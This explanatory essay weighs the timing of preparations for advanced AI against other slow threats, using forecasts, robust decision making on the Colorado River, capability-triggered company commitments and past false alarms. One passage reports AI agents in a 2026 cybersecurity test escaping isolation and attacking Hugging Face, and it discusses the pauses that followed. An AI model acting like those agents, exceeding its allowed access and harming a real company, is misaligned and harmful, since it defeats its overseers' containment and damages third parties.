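Suppose that AI able to do most human work has a 5% chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't arrived already, and that a preparation takes five years. If we start now, the chance that AI arrives before we are ready is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If we start in five years, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The table gives this chance for other lead times.

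| Lead time | Start now | Start in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 26% |
| 5 years | 23% | 40% |
| 10 years | 40% | 54% |
| 50 years | 92% | 94% |

Suppose a preparation costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100 if it is ready in time. With a five-year lead time, waiting five years to start raises the expected loss by 17.5 but saves about 2 in expected costs, because AI may arrive before we have spent anything. Waiting is therefore better only if what we learn in the meantime is worth more than about 15. Learning that we don't need the preparation can't be worth that much, because it would save us at most 10.

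Learning which preparation we need could be worth more. Suppose our first choice has a probability *q* of being right and is useless if it is wrong, and in five years we will know the right one. There are three plans, with these expected values:

- Start now and stick with the first choice: 77.4*q* − 10.
- Wait five years, then start the right one: 59.9 − 7.7, or about 52.1.
- Start now, and switch in five years if the first choice was wrong: 77.4*q* + 52.1(1 − *q*) − 10.

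Starting now and sticking with the first choice is better than waiting only if that choice has more than about an 80% chance of being right. If people can switch later, the threshold falls to about 40%. Someone who says it is too early to know what to prepare for should therefore say how likely the best current guess is to be wrong, and why people couldn't correct it later.

These figures assume that the yearly chance stays the same. If AI couldn't arrive in the next ten years, we could start a five-year preparation in five years without extra risk. We could also safely wait if we could rely on a warning at least five years before AI arrived. But if most of the risk falls in the next three years, the preparation will probably be late even if we start now, and we should look for something quicker.

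### Whether a warning will come

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that we can't rely on such a warning. The essay begins with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but only 10% responded when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

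Yudkowsky thinks the students worried less about whether there was a fire than about looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and most alarms are false. But when it sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He predicted that there would be no such signal for AGI. People could dispute any sign short of AGI itself, as they did when a computer beat the world chess champion and many concluded that chess was easier than they had thought.

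Yudkowsky added that Enrico Fermi, like Wilbur Wright, misjudged a breakthrough that was near. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky also describes questioning a panel of AI experts, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two answered. This is one person's anecdote, but the question is worth asking anyone who is confident about what AI cannot do over a longer period.

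He advises asking people who want to wait what they are waiting for. If they can't say which sign would make them start, what they would do then, and how much time they would have left, they probably don't have a plan and are just putting the work off.

Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, thought Yudkowsky expected too much of a warning. In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) pointed out that people became cautious about the ozone hole, nuclear weapons and genetic engineering without any single moment that made it acceptable to worry. Warnings can also work gradually, as more people speak up and more evidence appears. People can also build alarms deliberately.

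In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 joined the attack. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until late August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI announced a wider pause after another incident in September.

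That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. Yudkowsky had expected prestigious heads of AI groups to keep dismissing such fears until AGI was almost complete. He was wrong about Amodei and Altman, but he was right that agreement would be hard to reach. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and forecasters still disagree widely about when AGI will arrive.

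As Grace's examples suggest, people acted on the warning without first agreeing on what it meant. Most of the pauses were short, though, and each company decided on its own. The first pauses came after the agents had attacked a real company. A warning like that can prompt a quick response, but if the danger is only a year or two away, it comes too late for a preparation that takes five years.

### Robust decision making on the Colorado River

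Robust decision making, the method Lempert and colleagues proposed at RAND, helps people choose what to prepare and when. Planners start with a proposed plan rather than an agreed forecast, look for futures in which the plan would fail, and try to improve it.

Groves, Fischbach and colleagues (2013) described one application in *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River*, part of a study, led by the US Bureau of Reclamation, that looked ahead to 2060. The river supplies nearly 40 million people.

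1. **List the options and define failure.** People in the region submitted more than 150 proposals for saving water or finding more, and planners combined options into four portfolios. One kind of failure was Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, falling below 1,000 feet above sea level.
2. **Vary the assumptions.** The planners combined many possible sequences of wet and dry years with six forecasts of demand and two ways of operating the reservoirs. This gave 23,508 futures.
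3. **Find where the plan fails.** The researchers searched the failures for common features. Lake Mead was vulnerable if the river's long-run flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought brought less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.)
4. **Revise the plan.** They tested the portfolios in the same futures. Saving water in cities and on farms was useful in nearly all of them, while expensive projects such as desalination mattered mainly in the drier ones.
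5. **Set signposts.** A signpost is an observation that tells planners to change course, such as the river's flow dropping below a stated level. In the simulations, crossing a signpost brought in further options.

The researchers could find these weaknesses without deciding how likely a dry future was. That likelihood still matters for deciding how much to spend, but the results made it easier to discuss. The river had averaged about 15 million acre-feet a year over the previous century, so even a modest long-run decline could be dangerous if combined with a severe drought.

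Since 2000 the Colorado River's flow has averaged only about 12 million acre-feet a year, and in July 2022 Lake Mead fell to about 1,040 feet above sea level. Federal officials had asked the states that share the river for large cuts that June, but the states missed the August deadline, and those that draw on the lake did not agree on a smaller package until the following May. Planners can choose a good signpost for when to act and still have no agreement on how to divide the cuts.

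Las Vegas, which gets most of its water from the lake, had taken a more direct precaution. Its water authority began building a deeper intake in 2008 and finished it in 2015. When the lake fell below the city's highest intake in 2022, the city could still draw water. If the authority had waited until then to start building, the deeper intake would have been finished about seven years too late.

The method can only find failures in the futures that planners include. Hydrologists have good models of rivers, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI will affect society. Planners would have to work with rough scenarios for AI, and testing thousands of variations of a bad scenario wouldn't make the scenario more reliable.

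### Preparations for AI

In their April 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues looked for preparations that would be useful whether very capable AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. They recommend training government experts and improving their ability to test AI systems, follow trends and work with other countries. They contrast these with policies whose value depends on the arrival date, such as strict near-term safety rules, which make most sense if very capable AI is coming soon. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, which Sarma and colleagues then checked and revised.

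Different preparations call for different kinds of evidence. Governments should base security measures on what AI systems can do before release, because a model that could help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern even if nobody sells it. Help for displaced workers can respond to actual job losses and wages, but governments have to build the delivery systems years earlier, because new unemployment insurance and retraining programmes require legislation and staff.

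In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) worry that people may make decisions too slowly to keep up with AI. They think AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, while people would still think, meet and vote at their usual pace. If events had moved ten times faster during the Cuban Missile Crisis, it would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. They also mention that US regulators held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they had to give at least 15 days' notice. An agency could shorten such delays before the next emergency.

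MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people need to tackle some problems before AI is capable enough to help solve them. For example, rivals may be willing to share power or the benefits of AI while nobody knows who will win, but the likely winner has less reason to agree once the result is clear. They therefore want people to start on such agreements now, spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and develop AI tools that help people make decisions together.

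Some of these proposals depend heavily on a very fast acceleration. Others, such as removing unnecessary delays in government, would be useful without it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue for resilience, which means preparing people to limit the harm and recover when something goes wrong. For example, better email filters and more secure software protect people from AI-assisted attacks whichever model the attackers use. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because a failure or abuse at one of them would then affect everyone.

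The table tests some of these proposals against an early and a late arrival.

| Preparation | If very capable AI arrives by 2030 | If it arrives around 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Government experts who can test AI | Useful if hiring starts at once | Useful, but the tests will need replacing |
| Better unemployment insurance and retraining | May not be ready | Useful |
| Strict safety rules now | Could prevent a disaster | Could hold back useful products for decades |
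| Agreements to share power or benefits | Possible only while the winner is unclear | More time to negotiate, but less urgency |
| More secure software | Partly ready, and useful immediately | Useful |

Strict rules are the preparation that most clearly depends on predicting when a technology will arrive. A government could reduce the harm from a wrong prediction by giving the rules an expiry date, so that legislators would have to look at the evidence again before renewing them.

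Sarma and colleagues also present the opposing case, that too much preparation takes money and attention away from present problems and that badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the products that companies never developed. If the shortest forecasts are right, many of the preparations would be late, so they suggest giving priority to the ones that people can complete quickly.

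### Commitments tied to measured capabilities

Some AI companies have tried to solve the timing problem with conditional promises. They describe a dangerous ability in advance and promise specific safeguards if testing shows that a model has it. Such a promise doesn't require anyone to forecast when the ability will appear, and it makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing the result, that the ability isn't so dangerous.

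Two events in 2026 show how much such promises can leave open. In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The revised pledge was therefore weakest in a close race, when developers are likely to be most tempted to neglect safety, but also when a pause is most likely to let a less careful rival take the lead.

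Then in September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. It began releasing the model two days later and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The trigger did lead to a response, but anyone who expected the highest danger level to stop a release would have been surprised. A developer making such a promise needs to specify the response as clearly as the test.

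Sarma and colleagues advise governments to choose concrete triggers for reconsidering their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. But they are wary of "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. Policy has changed little even though AI has already passed many tests that once seemed remarkable, and the right response can depend on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

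Their second trigger illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Whether this is about halfway to the trigger depends on whether "leading" research means the same as automating it.

A compromise is to make the review automatic but leave the final decision to judgment. If an independent tester finds the ability, the developer has to pause the next step for a fixed period, such as 30 days, while officials examine the evidence and publish their reasons for continuing or not. The developer then can't avoid making a decision. The rule would work best if it applied to the whole industry, because then no company would fall behind by obeying it.

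### Preparations for settlements in space

Most preparations for a self-sustaining settlement can wait until there are signs that someone is building one, because construction would take decades and everyone could see it. A government doesn't need a policy today on schools for children on Mars. Research on whether people can have healthy children in low gravity is an exception, because it could take decades and settlers would need the results before they started families.

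Rules about ownership may also be easier to agree on early. Countries accepted the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans them from claiming territory on the Moon or Mars, before anyone had landed on either. The treaty also illustrates Collingridge's dilemma, because it leaves unclear whether a company may own what it mines. MacAskill and Moorhouse want work on property claims in space to begin soon, since AI could make resources there valuable much earlier than people expect. If they are wrong about the speed, early work on the rules would waste little effort, but a detailed treaty might not suit the technology that arrives.

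Precautions against contaminating Mars have an even earlier deadline, because they need to be ready before the first crewed landing.

A settlement would also be very slow insurance. If the disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year and the settlement takes 50 years, there is a 92% chance that the disaster comes first. People who fear an AI disaster in the next few decades would do better to spend the money on protection that would be ready sooner.

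How much to spend on benefits a century away depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which we reduce the value of future money. Pindyck calculates that $100 in 100 years is worth about $14 today at a rate of 2% and about $2 at 4%. If we think the two rates are equally likely, the average value is about $8, whereas the average rate, 3%, gives only about $5. Uncertainty about the discount rate therefore makes distant benefits worth more than the average rate suggests, but a project that pays off in a hundred years is still worthwhile only if its benefits are many times its cost.

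### Wrong targets, false alarms and weak precautions

People who prepare early may prepare for the wrong danger. In 2017 Yudkowsky said people could already work on problems such as getting a system that learns from rewards to recognise the goals its designers intended. The leading systems of 2026 are built around language models, so researchers who prepared for a different design may have had to start again on parts of the problem. Some of their ideas and training could still be useful, so they weren't necessarily wrong to start early. But the risk of having to start again is a reason to prefer general skills and tests to defences that work against only one kind of AI.

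False alarms can also lead to deaths and loss of trust. In early 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Officials feared a pandemic like the one in 1918, and the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country. It had vaccinated more than 40 million people by the time it suspended the programme in December. The virus never spread widely, but the vaccine was linked to about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

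Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the episode for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They criticized officials for treating making the vaccine and giving it as a single decision. Making it took months, so it was sensible to start early, but officials could then have stored it and watched for more outbreaks. Flu might have spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people, but waiting would have let officials learn more before exposing millions of people to side effects.

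Fear of false alarms can lead to too little preparation. The United States released tens of millions of N95 masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic, which was milder than many had feared, and did not replace most of them. In March 2020, health officials said the stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks the country might need in a full pandemic. Masks work against many respiratory diseases, so nobody needed to predict the coronavirus to see that they would be useful.

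We can't tell from these cases which mistake is more common. But the masks would have done little harm if no pandemic had come, whereas the vaccination programme went ahead without a pandemic and harmed people. People forgive a false alarm more easily when the response is cheap and can be stopped. Officials also keep more trust if they say beforehand that the threat may never appear and explain what evidence would make them stop.

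However, robust options may be too weak. Masks slow a pandemic but don't end it, and resilience is little use against a disaster nobody can recover from. More secure software might stop many AI attacks but still fail against a system that can find flaws faster than people can repair them. Planners should therefore test whether their robust options would work in the worst plausible futures, and look for stronger options if they wouldn't.

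They can often prepare the stronger measure without using it, as officials could have done with the vaccine. A government that isn't ready to pause AI development could still pass a law specifying who may order a pause and for how long, and develop ways to check whether companies and other countries are complying. A pause might then take weeks to begin instead of years. People who think governments would use the power too readily have a reason to object even to these preparations, and legislators could partly address this by making every pause expire unless they vote to extend it.
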